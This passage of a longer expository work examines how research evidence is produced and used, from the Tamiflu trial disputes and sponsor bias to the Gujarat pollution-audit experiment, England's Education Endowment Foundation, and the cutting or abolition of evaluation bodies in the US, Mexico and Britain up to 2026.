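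Governments had already spent large sums on flu drugs. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2013 that the health department had bought £424 million of Tamiflu since 2006, and £136 million of Relenza. The department wrote off £74 million of the Tamiflu because of poor records of how the NHS had stored it during the 2009 pandemic. The United States had spent more than $1.3 billion on antiviral drugs for its stockpile.

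Roche rejected the review's conclusions. It said regulators in about 100 countries had approved the drug, and criticised the reviewers for ignoring observational studies of patients treated outside trials. The second point had some force, because the trials mostly enrolled people who were otherwise fairly healthy, and too few became seriously ill for researchers to measure any effect on deaths.

An observational study by Stella Muthuri and colleagues, also published in 2014 and partly funded by Roche, covered more than 29,000 patients admitted to hospital during the 2009 pandemic. Patients given Tamiflu or a similar drug had 19% lower odds of dying. But doctors had chosen who got treatment, and patients who died soon after admission had less opportunity to receive it. Statistical adjustment may not have removed the resulting bias.

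In a 2015 *Lancet* paper, Joanna Dobson and colleagues reanalysed the Tamiflu trials using data on individual patients. Among people who turned out to have flu, the drug cut hospital admissions from 1.7% to 0.6% and complications needing antibiotics from 8.7% to 4.9%. A foundation that had received money from Roche funded the work. The results differed from Cochrane's partly because the Cochrane reviewers counted everyone who had taken the drug, whether or not they had flu. Doctors often prescribe Tamiflu before they have a test result, and the reviewers suspected that the drug affected the antibody tests used to decide who had been infected. Dobson's approach is better for measuring the drug's effect on flu, provided those tests are reliable, while Cochrane's is closer to measuring the effect a government would get by distributing the drug in a pandemic.

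*Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, a 2016 overview, found general agreement that Tamiflu shortens symptoms by up to a day. It could not explain why a drug that did little for healthy people appeared to save the lives of very sick ones. Even so, it recommended the drug for hospital patients with confirmed flu and advised governments to keep stockpiles if they could distribute them quickly. In 2023, Ryan Hanula and colleagues combined 15 trials covering 6,295 infected outpatients and did not find that Tamiflu significantly reduced hospital admissions. The dispute continues because their estimate allowed for either a large reduction or a small increase.

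The review had a more obvious effect on access to evidence than on the use of Tamiflu. American health authorities continued to recommend the drug, although the World Health Organization downgraded it on its list of essential medicines in 2017. In October 2014 the European Medicines Agency adopted a policy of publishing the clinical reports that companies submit with new applications. For drugs the policy covered, later reviewers would not have to spend years asking for these reports.

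### How much the sponsor matters

Researchers have compared large numbers of studies by who paid for them, because two disputed drugs cannot show how often companies mislead people, and reviewers write more about scandals than about uneventful trials. For a Cochrane review published in 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues collected 75 papers that had made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable results, and 34% more likely to draw favourable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

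Sloppier methods could not explain the difference Lundh's team found. Sponsored trials did about as well as others on the usual checks for bias, and better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who was getting which treatment. The reboxetine trials were mostly well run too. A sponsor can influence a result without breaking any rule of trial design by comparing its drug with a low dose of a rival drug, choosing outcomes that favor its own, or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Checking each published trial carefully will not reveal the unpublished ones.

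Published trials of antidepressants commonly exaggerated the drugs' effects, and reboxetine was an extreme case. Eyding and colleagues cite a study that compared the versions of antidepressant trials that the FDA reviewed with the versions published in journals. The published versions overstated the drugs' effects by an average of 32%, and by between 11% and 69% for individual drugs.

Companies that sell teaching programmes seem to produce a similar bias. *Average effect sizes in developer-commissioned and independent evaluations* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared studies in the What Works Clearinghouse, the American government's database of education research. Evaluations that a programme's developer had carried out or commissioned reported substantially larger effects than independent ones. An article on an earlier version of the study, reposted in St. Cloud State University's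 *The dark side of education research*, said they were 70% larger.

Wolf and colleagues found evidence against the idea that developers report larger effects because their programmes are better or because they know which ones are good enough to be worth testing. Wolf suspects that a company whose trial fails is likely to call it a "pilot" and leave it unpublished. The choice of test is probably another cause. Effects tend to be larger when the people measuring them wrote the test, since pupils on the programme may have practised exactly what it covers.

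All these comparisons are observational. Companies do not choose at random which products to test or whom to hire, so some of the gap may reflect real differences between the products. Someone would have to vary payment deliberately to find out whether it changes what an evaluator reports.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, a co-founder of J-PAL, ran such an experiment with three other economists and the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. 3ie was among the funders. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

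Gujarat's High Court created an audit system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Each highly polluting factory had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its emissions and sent a report to the regulator. The court anticipated some of the conflicts of interest, so auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

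These safeguards did not work. Factories could still choose an auditor known for leniency, and they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for a report. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements. The regulator did little more than formally review the reports because it did not believe them. Industry representatives went to court to abolish the requirement, arguing that the regulator did nothing with the audits.

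The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Most of them made textiles. The researchers chose about half by lottery for a new system and left the rest under the old one. They changed four things for the plants under the new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
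- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a randomly chosen 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

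Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at some plants under the old system. The legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded it, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
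|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or 80%, but some false reporting continued, as the table shows.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants where the new rules applied than at plants that had hired them directly. These firms knew how to measure pollution properly but had chosen not to when the factory was their customer, so the improvement in reporting did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

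The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey measured emissions at plants under both systems. The comparison excluded plants that were receiving more frequent government inspections in another experiment by the same researchers. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, and the dirtiest plants made the largest reductions. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. If it had never punished anyone, accurate audits might have given factories little reason to clean up.

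The researchers tested the four changes as a bundle, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. They found some evidence, though not from random assignment, that paying auditors for accuracy helped further in the second year. They also argue that the changes depended on one another. If pay had risen without back-checks, auditors could have kept the extra money and still taken bribes. With back-checks alone, auditors could still have won business by being lenient with factories. Randomly assigned auditors who were paid too little would have had to skip some measurements.

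The experiment also left open who would pay for such a system. The researchers had raised the money for the central pool, so factories under the new system got their audits free. A government that copied the system would have to charge the factories or pay the auditors itself, and factories might resist a compulsory fee nearly twice what they had been paying. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

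Few governments had tried anything similar. In the United States, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change financial auditors regularly, but Congress left this requirement out of its 2002 reform of corporate auditing. Duflo and her coauthors knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator, which had helped design the experiment and had seen the false readings, began assigning auditors at random.

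## English schools from 2011 to 2022: an endowed evaluation charity

In November 2010 Michael Gove, England's education secretary, announced an endowment to raise standards in struggling schools. Two charities, the Sutton Trust and Impetus, used £125 million from his department to set up the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) the next year. Gaunt (2011) reported in *125m fund to boost under-performing schools* that the charities would assess applications and allocate the grants. They also supplied all seven of the first trustees, according to ACER, an Australian education research body. Ministers therefore had less say over what EEF tested than they had at NICE, where they chose which drugs to refer.

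An endowment is a sum given at the start that the giver cannot easily withdraw. Suppose an education secretary has championed a reading scheme and evaluators find that it had no effect. If the evaluators' budget is renewed every year, the minister can cut it and say the cut is to save money, without mentioning the result. America's Institute of Education Sciences faced this risk because Congress set its budget annually. EEF already had its money, so a displeased minister would have had to take it back from a charity while the unwelcome report was in the news.

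The protection had limits. EEF intended to spend the endowment over 15 years and to award as much as £200 million with the help of investments and fundraising, according to a statement quoted in SourceWatch's *Education Endowment Foundation*. Other funders have since given more than £40 million (Education Endowment Foundation's *Support the EEF*). But EEF would eventually need more government money, and in 2022 ministers gave it another £137 million. EEF also relied on the education department's database for pupils' test scores. Education Endowment Foundation's *Governance* lists two current trustees who also sit on the department's board, including Kevan Collins, EEF's first chief executive.

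### One trial from proposal to publication

Universities, charities and schools proposed most of the programmes that EEF tested. They applied for grants with evidence that their ideas were promising, and reviewers judged the applications. One applicant was SAPERE, a charity that trains teachers in Philosophy for Children. Pupils on the programme watch a short film or hear a story, then discuss an idea in it, such as fairness or truth.

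A first trial in 48 schools had found that pupils made about two extra months' progress in reading and maths. Critics complained that the evaluators had not tested whether chance could explain the gain. EEF rated the result only three out of five for security (Schools Week's *EEF defends philosophy report*) but thought the approach promising. It set aside £1.2 million for a trial in 200 schools (Tes' *Results-boosting primary school philosophy lesson to be trialled across 200 schools*).

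EEF drew its evaluators from a panel of independent research organisations, so SAPERE could not hire its own. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) took on the second philosophy trial. In *Philosophy for Children*, Styles set out the protocol, which named the main outcome in advance as disadvantaged pupils' reading scores in the 2019 national tests at the end of primary school. Because these were national tests, SAPERE had no part in writing the questions, and schools did not have to set an extra exam.

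NFER invited schools where more than a quarter of pupils had at some point qualified for free school meals. Before a school could enter the lottery, its head teacher had to sign an agreement, send in pupils' details and have the pupils fill in a questionnaire. NFER also phoned each school to explain what taking part involved, hoping that fewer would drop out later. The programme cost £10,500 per school over three years. Schools that won a place would pay £4,800 of this, and comparison schools would receive £5,700 in cash, equal to the rest of the cost, near the end of the trial.

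An NFER statistician then assigned the schools at random, aiming for 75 in the programme and 125 in the comparison group. Two groups of 100 would have been slightly better statistically, but SAPERE might have struggled to train that many schools. The design gave the trial about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.125 standard deviations among disadvantaged pupils. NFER also promised to write a detailed analysis plan before it received the final scores.

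*Evaluation of philosophy for children* (Lord, Dirie and colleagues, 2021) reported that the programme did not improve reading or maths. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Philosophy for Children effectiveness trial* reported that 96% of teachers thought their pupils had become more respectful of other people's opinions. The pupils' own answers showed no improvement in their social skills, although the survey measured these with only two questions. After two years, 35 of the 75 schools were not running the programme at the expected level, and six of those had never started. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering schools the training, and a school that followed it closely might do better.

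EEF rates the security of each result with up to five "padlocks", taking into account the trial's design and size, how many pupils dropped out and whether the groups were similar. The second philosophy trial received all five. EEF published the result and said it had no plans for another trial. It added that schools that liked the lessons for other reasons should not be discouraged, because the lessons had done no harm.

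EEF publishes every finding and archives the data, according to its head of evaluation, Nevill, in *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?* Researchers at Durham University reanalyse the main results. EEF also published reports on two trials it stopped early because schools or providers could not run the programmes properly. It published the results of a troubled £1 million trial of two programmes that used phonics, a method of teaching reading that ministers had promoted for years. Pupils on one programme gained a month, while those on the other, Fresh Start, fell at least two months behind, according to IE Today's *EEF phonics study ‘should be interpreted with caution’*.

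### The Nuffield language programme

EEF's clearest success is the Nuffield Early Language Intervention, in which trained teaching assistants work on vocabulary and storytelling with four- and five-year-olds, individually and in small groups. In the first trial, children on a 30-week version made about four months' extra progress in language, and children on a 20-week version made about two. The trial got four padlocks because 11% of the pupils did not complete all the final tests (Education Endowment Foundation's *Nuffield Early Language Intervention* (2016)). In a second trial, run in 193 schools under everyday conditions, children gained three months. EEF granted £526,443 for it (Education Endowment Foundation's *Nuffield Early Language Intervention (re-grant)*).

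The second trial finished in May 2020, when the pandemic had closed schools to most pupils. The education department wanted a way to help young children catch up, and it offered the programme to every state school in England with a reception class. More than 6,500 schools registered in the first year and another 4,000 over the next two, according to EdCentral, an education research site. NFER's evaluation of the national programme found that children gained four months on average, and disadvantaged children seven (Weinstein, in *Nuffield Early Language Intervention in the making*). Like Kefauver's drug bill in 1962, the programme was adopted quickly because it was ready when a crisis created demand for it.

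### Lortie-Forgues and Inglis

By early 2019 EEF had committed over £110 million to evaluating 190 programmes, 150 of them in randomised trials. More than half the schools in England had taken part, according to Nevill. Few of the programmes did as well as the Nuffield one.

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, examined 82 of EEF's trials and 59 from the evaluation arm of America's Institute of Education Sciences. They chose these two funders because both require all results to be published, so failed trials would not be missing. The 141 trials covered more than 1.2 million pupils. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations. The average 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with a trial's data, was 0.30 standard deviations wide.

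A trial with exactly those figures would have an interval from −0.09 to 0.21. That range runs from slight harm to nearly the benefit of a year of schooling, since American pupils of about 11 improve by about 0.23 standard deviations a year on standardised reading tests. A head teacher could not tell from this result whether to buy the programme or drop it.

To decide which trials were informative, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis compared the hypothesis that the programme had no effect with the hypothesis that it worked, with an effect probably between 0 and 0.4 and more likely near the bottom of that range. They calculated how much more probable each trial's result was under one hypothesis than the other, a ratio called a Bayes factor. If the ratio was less than three to one in either direction, they called the trial uninformative. By this test, 40% of trials were uninformative, 38% favoured no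 effect and 23% favoured a benefit (figures are rounded). They first published the uninformative share as 57%, but corrected it after Adrian Simpson, a Durham University researcher, alerted them to a software problem.

They suggested three possible reasons for the poor results. The research that inspired the programmes may have been unreliable, good ideas may have been badly turned into lessons, or the programmes may have helped too little for the trials to detect. The third is plausible, because the average trial had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06.

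### Whether small and null results are useful

Nevill replied that a result near zero still helps schools, because it can show that a popular product is no better than ordinary teaching and so save them money. She added that the trials record costs, how lessons were delivered and other outcomes. A trial would need more than 800 schools to detect an effect of 0.05, and would cost nearly £5 million at the philosophy trial's cost per school. EEF preferred to test more programmes and combine the results.

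Her defence works well for the philosophy trial, which was large enough for its result to make a substantial benefit unlikely. It is weaker for trials with wide confidence intervals, which leave open whether a programme is useless or worth buying, even when its price is known. Nevill therefore went too far in claiming that all of the EEF's trials were informative under a better definition.

EEF's deputy chief executive, Stephen Fraser, said that about half its published projects had shown a positive impact (Staufenberg, in *Most EEF trials ‘don’t tell us anything’, say researchers*). In Lortie-Forgues and Inglis's sample, 60% of EEF's estimates were positive, but only 18% were both positive and statistically significant by the usual standard. Fraser's figure probably included many small gains that could have been due to chance.

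Simpson, in *Whose Prior is it Anyway?*, objected to the definition of "uninformative", which depends on how large an effect one expects from a programme that works. Most of the researchers had designed their trials to detect larger effects than Lortie-Forgues and Inglis assumed. If one expects effects about twice as large, the uninformative share drops to 29%. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, in *The value of consensus priors*, answered that the assumptions should reflect what outside researchers would believe, because the results of large trials should matter to the wider research community, not only to the people who ran them. They recalculated the share under 12 sets of assumptions and got between 28% and 57%, so the exact figure is debatable, but more than a quarter of the trials left the main question open under every set.

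Larger trials might help. Sims (2020), in *Informing Better Trial Design*, argued that they were feasible and affordable, but Lortie-Forgues and Inglis doubted this. The three later wrote a paper together with other researchers, including Ben Styles, who wrote the philosophy protocol. Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, found that EEF's trials had not become appreciably more precise up to 2025, although Nevill had said that the trials were growing. They named the Nuffield programme as one of only two that had consistently worked in EEF trials. Its trials were also unusual in measuring the skill it taught, spoken language, while most trials used broad tests of reading or maths. Testing the skill taught makes an effect easier to detect but harder to compare with those of other programmes.

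Sims and colleagues recommend testing the idea behind a programme with cheaper experiments before paying for a large trial. One EEF project taught children hand exercises, on the theory that faster handwriting would free their attention for what they were writing. The exercises did not make them write faster, and a small study could have shown this first. For programmes already in wide use, the researchers would often replace randomised trials with comparisons based on existing pupil records. They cite a study of 14 programmes in which such comparisons typically differed from the randomised results by 0.03 standard deviations. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in most trials, but it is half the average effect, so records alone could easily make a useless programme look like a typical one.

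### Getting the evidence to teachers

Most teachers do not read trial reports, so EEF and the Sutton Trust offered them the Teaching and Learning Toolkit, a free website that estimates how many months of progress pupils gain from approaches such as better feedback. It also shows what each approach costs and how strong the evidence is. Head teachers had a practical reason to use it because in 2011 the government began paying schools extra money for each poor pupil, the pupil premium, and largely left heads to decide how to spend it. Thousands of schools were soon using the toolkit, which then summarised more than 5,500 studies, according to the Sutton Trust.

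The toolkit was easy to use partly because it simplified a lot. Nevill acknowledged that its estimates often combined studies that differed in quality, age group, subject and country. EEF was having some 10,000 studies recoded so that it could remove the weak ones, and she expected this to lower all the estimates. Schools had therefore been choosing approaches using estimates that were probably too high.

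EEF also tested whether sending research to teachers does any good. It paid for two trials in 13,323 primary schools, called the Literacy Octopus because of their many arms (Education Endowment Foundation's *New EEF trial results*). In the larger trial, of about 12,500 schools, four organisations experienced in education research sent out printed summaries, magazines and other materials on teaching literacy. In the other, 823 schools were offered similar resources with light support, such as seminars on how to use them.

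Neither approach improved the attainment of ten- and eleven-year-olds (NFER's *Independent evaluation of the Literacy Octopus suggests more effective ways*). The larger trial received five padlocks. Its evaluators thought the materials were probably a small part of what schools received that year, and that teachers might need help using them to change their lessons (Education Endowment Foundation's *Literacy Octopus Dissemination Trial*). EEF concluded that teachers needed "structured and intensive support" (Schools Week's *Teachers need to learn about research, says Education Endowment Foundation*). That may be right, but the Octopus trials tested only light support.

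The Brazilian mayors in Hjort's experiment acted on research, but they only had to send letters. A head teacher with a literacy summary had to persuade a whole staff to change their everyday teaching.

### The What Works Network

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, argued in 2012 for a version of NICE for social policy. The next year the government launched the What Works Network, which brought together NICE, EEF and other centres. David Halpern, a psychologist who advised the Cabinet Office, promoted the network inside government for ten years. Its centres have together carried out more than 500 evaluations, according to the Institute for Government's *Government and academia*.

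The centres shared a name but were set up very differently. The table compares four of them and includes the annual budgets that Gough and Sharples (2018) listed for EEF and the policing centre in *What Works Centres as intermediary organisations between users and producers of research*.

| Centre | Money | Legal form | How its findings reached decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | Health department funding, about 600 staff | Statutory public body | The NHS had to pay for drugs it approved |
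| EEF | £125 million endowment, £16.5 million a year | Charity | Schools chose whether to act, and ministers could fund a programme nationally |
| Policing centre | £1.5 million a year | Part of the College of Policing, the professional body | Police guidance and training |
| Wales Centre for Public Policy | Welsh government and a research council | Part of Cardiff University | It worked on questions the Welsh government needed answered |

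A centre's budget determined what it could do. An EEF trial cost about £500,000, so three would have used up the policing centre's annual budget. The UK government's *Key considerations around setting up a What Works Centre* says £750,000 to £1.5 million a year is enough to summarise existing research and perhaps build a toolkit. A centre with that budget has little to offer if the existing research is poor. The Mandarin's *A guide to setting up a What Works evidence centre* mentions one centre that was nicknamed the "What Doesn't Work Centre" because it found only negative results or badly designed studies.

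Only NICE could oblige anyone to pay for what it recommended. The others had to persuade people, and relied heavily on personal contact to do it. Vallance, MacKillop and colleagues interviewed 41 people in and around the centres in 2021 and 2022 for *Understanding the impact of knowledge brokering organizations*. They found that centres tried to gain influence by building close relationships with decision-makers and helping them use research, as well as by supplying it. The researchers work for the Wales centre, and its contacts were over-represented among the outsiders they interviewed. They also acknowledge that the centres had made limited progress in showing their own impact. The Economic and Social Research Council, which helped fund several centres, commissioned an evaluation of that spending. The evaluators had no comparison group and used interviews, surveys and records such as website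 statistics to try to work out what would have happened without the funding (ESRC, 2022).

Working closely with officials can make it harder to publish bad news. To address this, the Wales centre agreed with the Welsh government that it would always publish its findings, however they reflected on policy. It kept officials interested by answering their questions, but they could not suppress the answers. The centre had no endowment, so it still needed the government to keep funding it.

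The What Works Centre for Wellbeing had the opposite problem. Its subject was relevant to every department, and 17 government agencies helped fund it, but none of them was responsible for wellbeing. It had some influence, including on the Treasury's guidance for appraising public spending. Its former director wrote in *What next for 'what works'?* (Hey, 2025) that independence can leave a centre as "everyone’s friend, but no one’s best buddy". The centre closed in 2024 when its funding ran out.

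## Evidence bodies cut, merged or abolished from 2023 to 2026

Unlike the wellbeing centre, America's Office of Technology Assessment was established by law, but Congress still closed it in September 1995. Congress had created the office in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology, under a board split equally between Democrats and Republicans. By 1995 it cost about $22 million a year. The Republicans who had just won both houses wanted to shrink government, starting with Congress itself. They argued that universities and other congressional agencies could give the same advice, and that the office's long studies often came too late. Its defenders replied that without it, members would have to judge technical claims with help from the agencies and companies making them.

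Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law that created it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, took up some similar work in 2002 but did not set up a dedicated science and technology team until 2019.

### The Institute of Education Sciences

In February 2025 the Trump administration began cancelling contracts at the Institute of Education Sciences, which did most of its research through outside firms. GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*, published on 1 December 2026, counts 108 cancelled contracts, some for studies required by law. Education officials told GAO that nobody had consulted the institute's acting director. Youth Today's *Education Department reinstates some research and data activities* (2025) reports that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, ended the research before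 the Senate confirmed Linda McMahon as education secretary.

The layoffs followed in March. The institute had 192 staff in January 2025 and 22 a year later. Its statistics centre, which collects national data on schools and colleges, went from 104 staff to 12. McMahon's department said the cuts reflected its commitment to efficiency and to directing resources to students, parents and teachers. It told a court that the institute needed only 20 people to meet its legal duties, but neither the department nor the institute could show GAO any analysis supporting that number.

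McMahon soon conceded that the cuts might have gone too far. "Sometimes you cut a little in the muscle," she told a House hearing in May 2025, according to *Layoffs Put Education Department's Research Arm "At Risk"* (Blake, 2026). Starting that September, the institute hired at least nine people, at least seven of whom it had laid off, and it later advertised at least 12 more jobs. GAO estimated that the layoffs had cost at least $19 million, mostly in severance and pay for people on leave.

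GAO concluded that the department had not understood what staff the institute needed. A department spokeswoman replied that the institute had kept delivering its main statistics and that hiring specialists was a sign of "disciplined, agile management". That description is hard to reconcile with the rehiring of people the department had just paid to leave. The president of the staff union said the government would now spend billions without knowing what worked.

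Congress had not asked for any of this and kept supporting the institute in the 2026 budget, according to IHEP's *Lawmakers maintain support for Institute of Education Sciences*. But the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decides when agencies receive the money Congress has voted, and it held back about $224 million of the institute's 2025 funds until May 2026. Sawchuk and Lieberman (2026), in *After Months of Standstill, Ed. Dept. Announces New Federal Research Funding*, found that 76% of the institute's 2025 research budget was still unspent at the end of June. Any 2025 money left after 30 September would go back to the Treasury. Nineteen senators, two of them Republicans, urged McMahon to speed up the spending, and a group of education organisations sued.

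The institute resumed making research grants in July and August 2026, when it awarded 11, all from applications submitted before Trump took office. It then announced about $250 million of grants for the 2027 financial year, its first research competition in more than 15 months. Researchers will choose from fewer topics, including literacy and science, and "hubs" will coordinate their work. The institute's acting commissioner, Matthew Soldner, argued that related studies would together reveal more than scattered ones. His argument has some merit, given how little many education trials have revealed individually, but officials will have more say over which questions researchers can ask.

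The director's fixed term and freedom to publish could protect a finding that the secretary disliked, but they did little to stop officials from cancelling studies before there was a finding. In September 2026, two people were doing five of the institute's six leadership jobs.

### Washington's other evaluators

Loren DeJonge Schulman's essay for FAS mentions the end of OMB's evidence team only in passing, without giving a date or reason. The Evidence Act remains in force. In August 2025, OMB (2025) told agencies to publish their next evidence plans alongside the president's budget and to assess the quality and independence of their own research and evaluation. Even agencies that had dismissed their evaluators had to report on this. Schulman's team had been responsible for pressing agencies about their answers.

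The cuts went beyond education. The *Evidence Capacity Pulse Report* (2025) from the Data Foundation, a Washington nonprofit, found that by mid-March 2025 the US government had eliminated the evaluation units at its personnel office and its aid agency, USAID. The Small Business Administration had removed all its evaluation staff, and the Labor Department had taken down a public database showing which job training programmes worked.

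Private firms that depended on federal contracts also lost more than 2,000 staff to layoffs and paid departures that month. MDRC, which had survived large layoffs under Reagan, was among the organisations that announced cuts. Some evaluations ended just before completion. Researchers had finished others but could not release them because the government had ordered them to stop work.

The Data Foundation relied partly on anonymous reports, and some of the firms that lost work belong to its coalition. However, it tried to verify the reports and corrected several false rumours, including one that researchers had lost their licences to use education data. Its later *2025-in-Review* (2025) gave the administration's stated aims as government efficiency and fiscal responsibility. The American Evaluation Association, the evaluators' professional body, instead reminded Trump in *Upholding The Foundations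 for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act* (2025) that he had signed the Evidence Act himself.

The administration closed USAID on 1 July 2025 and moved its remaining programmes to the State Department. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said that most of its spending did not serve American interests. The closure reduced both demand and funding for evaluations. A charity that might have wanted a trial of its USAID health programme, and helped pay for it, lost both the programme and the budget.

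Neither J-PAL nor 3ie closed. J-PAL's professors have their university salaries, but its field staff and unfinished trials have no such protection. 3ie has other donors, but they had shifted towards paying for particular projects, which left it less money to cover a sudden loss. 3ie has since joined five other organisations in a plan for common reporting standards and shared data, set out in its *Commitment to a Sustainable Evidence Infrastructure for Impact Evaluations*. The plan could make existing studies more useful, but it does not replace the money for new ones.

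### CONEVAL

Mexico abolished its evaluation council, CONEVAL, through a constitutional reform and a subsequent law. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador sent the reform to Congress on 5 February 2024 (Senado de la República, 2024). It proposed abolishing seven bodies, including CONEVAL and the agencies responsible for competition, telecommunications and access to information. Congress passed it that November, after Claudia Sheinbaum had succeeded him. In June 2025 the lower house voted 353 to 126 for the law implementing the reform for CONEVAL (Cámara de Diputados).

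The research group Data Cívica summarised the government's reasons as cutting public spending and ending duplicated work. México Evalúa, a think tank, responded that the real aim was to concentrate power and escape independent checks (Energía Debate, *Extinción de órganos reguladores, solo pretexto para debilitar contrapesos*). Lorena Piñón, an opposition deputy, objected that the national statistics institute, INEGI, produces data, while CONEVAL evaluated policies (Rojas, *Diputados aprueban la extinción del Coneval*). CONEVAL did not publicly oppose its abolition. In a statement that February, it counted 3,329 evaluations of federal social programmes since 2007 and asked legislators to ensure the work continued (CONEVAL, 2025).

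CONEVAL had less constitutional protection than people often say. A 2014 amendment promised it autonomy, but Congress never finished the change. The law that abolished it, Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones* (2025), still calls it a decentralised body under the welfare ministry. INEGI has full constitutional autonomy, so the work moved to a formally more independent institution.

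INEGI took over from CONEVAL on 17 July 2025 (LatinNews, *In brief*, 2025). It received CONEVAL's buildings and budget but not its staff, whose contracts were all ended by law. The law let INEGI hire the people it needed, within its budget and under an austerity rule. INEGI must measure poverty in each state at least every two years and keep new figures comparable with old ones.

Less than six weeks later, INEGI published its first poverty figures. The Consorcio por la Medición y la Evidencia (2025), a coalition of Mexican research groups that had called CONEVAL's end a significant loss, praised INEGI's professionalism and its decision to preserve CONEVAL's archive. The coalition also said that some indicators, such as access to health care and water, were not yet fully comparable.

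Evaluation changed more than measurement did. CONEVAL had mostly examined programmes one at a time. Under INEGI's *Modelo de Evaluación Integral de la Política de Desarrollo Social* (2026), the statistics institute assesses social policy as a whole, and the finance ministry oversees evaluations of individual programmes. INEGI will publish its main report every two years and shorter ones on particular themes in between. INEGI will examine whether social policy contributed to changes in people's lives, and will give less attention to what any single programme caused.

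The government's complaint about duplication had some basis. According to INEGI's document, outside experts and officials from CONEVAL and the finance ministry asked in 2023 for a clearer account of where the two bodies' evaluations overlapped. They also thought CONEVAL's focus on single programmes was too narrow to judge policy as a whole. INEGI has an interest in presenting the new arrangement as progress, but CONEVAL officials took part in that discussion. Still, a legislator who wants to know whether one scholarship scheme works will now depend mainly on evaluations overseen by the ministry that also manages the budget.

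Mexico also lost a critic of its official statistics. In 2016 INEGI changed how it measured household income, and the income of poor Mexicans appeared to jump by a third. CONEVAL publicly called the change "irregular" the same day (El Universal's *Mexico poverty agency objects irregular official statistics* (2016)). If INEGI made a similar change now, researchers outside government could object, but Mexico no longer has a second official body that measures poverty.

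### Britain's quieter changes

No British government set out to abolish its evidence bodies. Hey thinks the What Works Centre for Wellbeing was hard to sustain partly because of staff turnover at many of its partner organisations. Over its ten years, it kept losing supporters who knew what it did. When it closed, a research institute in Paris took over its website. Hey is puzzled that the centre attracted interest abroad when Britain would not sustain it.

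Cochrane's British groups lost their core grants in March 2023. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, which runs the health department's research funding, had announced the decision about two years earlier. It moved towards commissioning university teams to review questions the health service needed answered. That makes sense for a funder with particular questions, but each commission covers one review, while a permanent editorial team can keep hundreds up to date and remember why earlier reviewers rejected a trial.

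Cochrane itself continues, with funders and reviewers in many countries. In *Reimagining evidence synthesis for a changing world*, it says that fixed publications cannot keep up with what decision-makers need. It plans to open up the data behind its reviews and use human-supervised AI tools to collect evidence faster. It will need funding for that work, because volunteers cannot easily maintain a large database.

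NICE kept its staff and its role, but a trade deal changed its price limit. In December 2025 Britain agreed to pay more for new medicines, and in return the United States agreed to spare British medicines from new tariffs. NICE's usual limit would rise from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY (a year of life in full health). The British government said patients would get drugs NICE had previously refused and companies would invest more in Britain.

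When the NHS pays £35,000 for one QALY, other patients lose about 2.7 QALYs, compared with about 2.3 at the old limit, based on Karl Claxton's estimate of what the NHS gains from its existing spending. The patients who gain have a named disease and often a charity to speak for them, but nobody can identify those who lose, because their care gets slightly worse in many different places.

The health department also proposed letting ministers direct NICE on the threshold. There is a good argument for this, since how much to spend on health is a political choice and an elected minister can answer for it. But in the beta interferon dispute, ministers paid for the drugs without changing NICE's rules, so anyone could see that they had overridden its advice. If ministers set the threshold, a drug that passes because of a trade deal will look like any other drug that NICE approved.

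### What the survivors had

The table compares these bodies on four features that might have protected them. "Supporters" means people outside the body with a reason to defend it.

| Body | Legal basis | Funding | Supporters | Place in routine decisions | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Statute | Congress | Scientists, some legislators | None | Closed in 1995 |
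| Institute of Education Sciences | Statute | Congress | Researchers, some states | National statistics | Partly rebuilt |
| OMB evidence team | None of its own | OMB's budget | Federal evaluators | Oversight of agencies' evidence plans | Disbanded |
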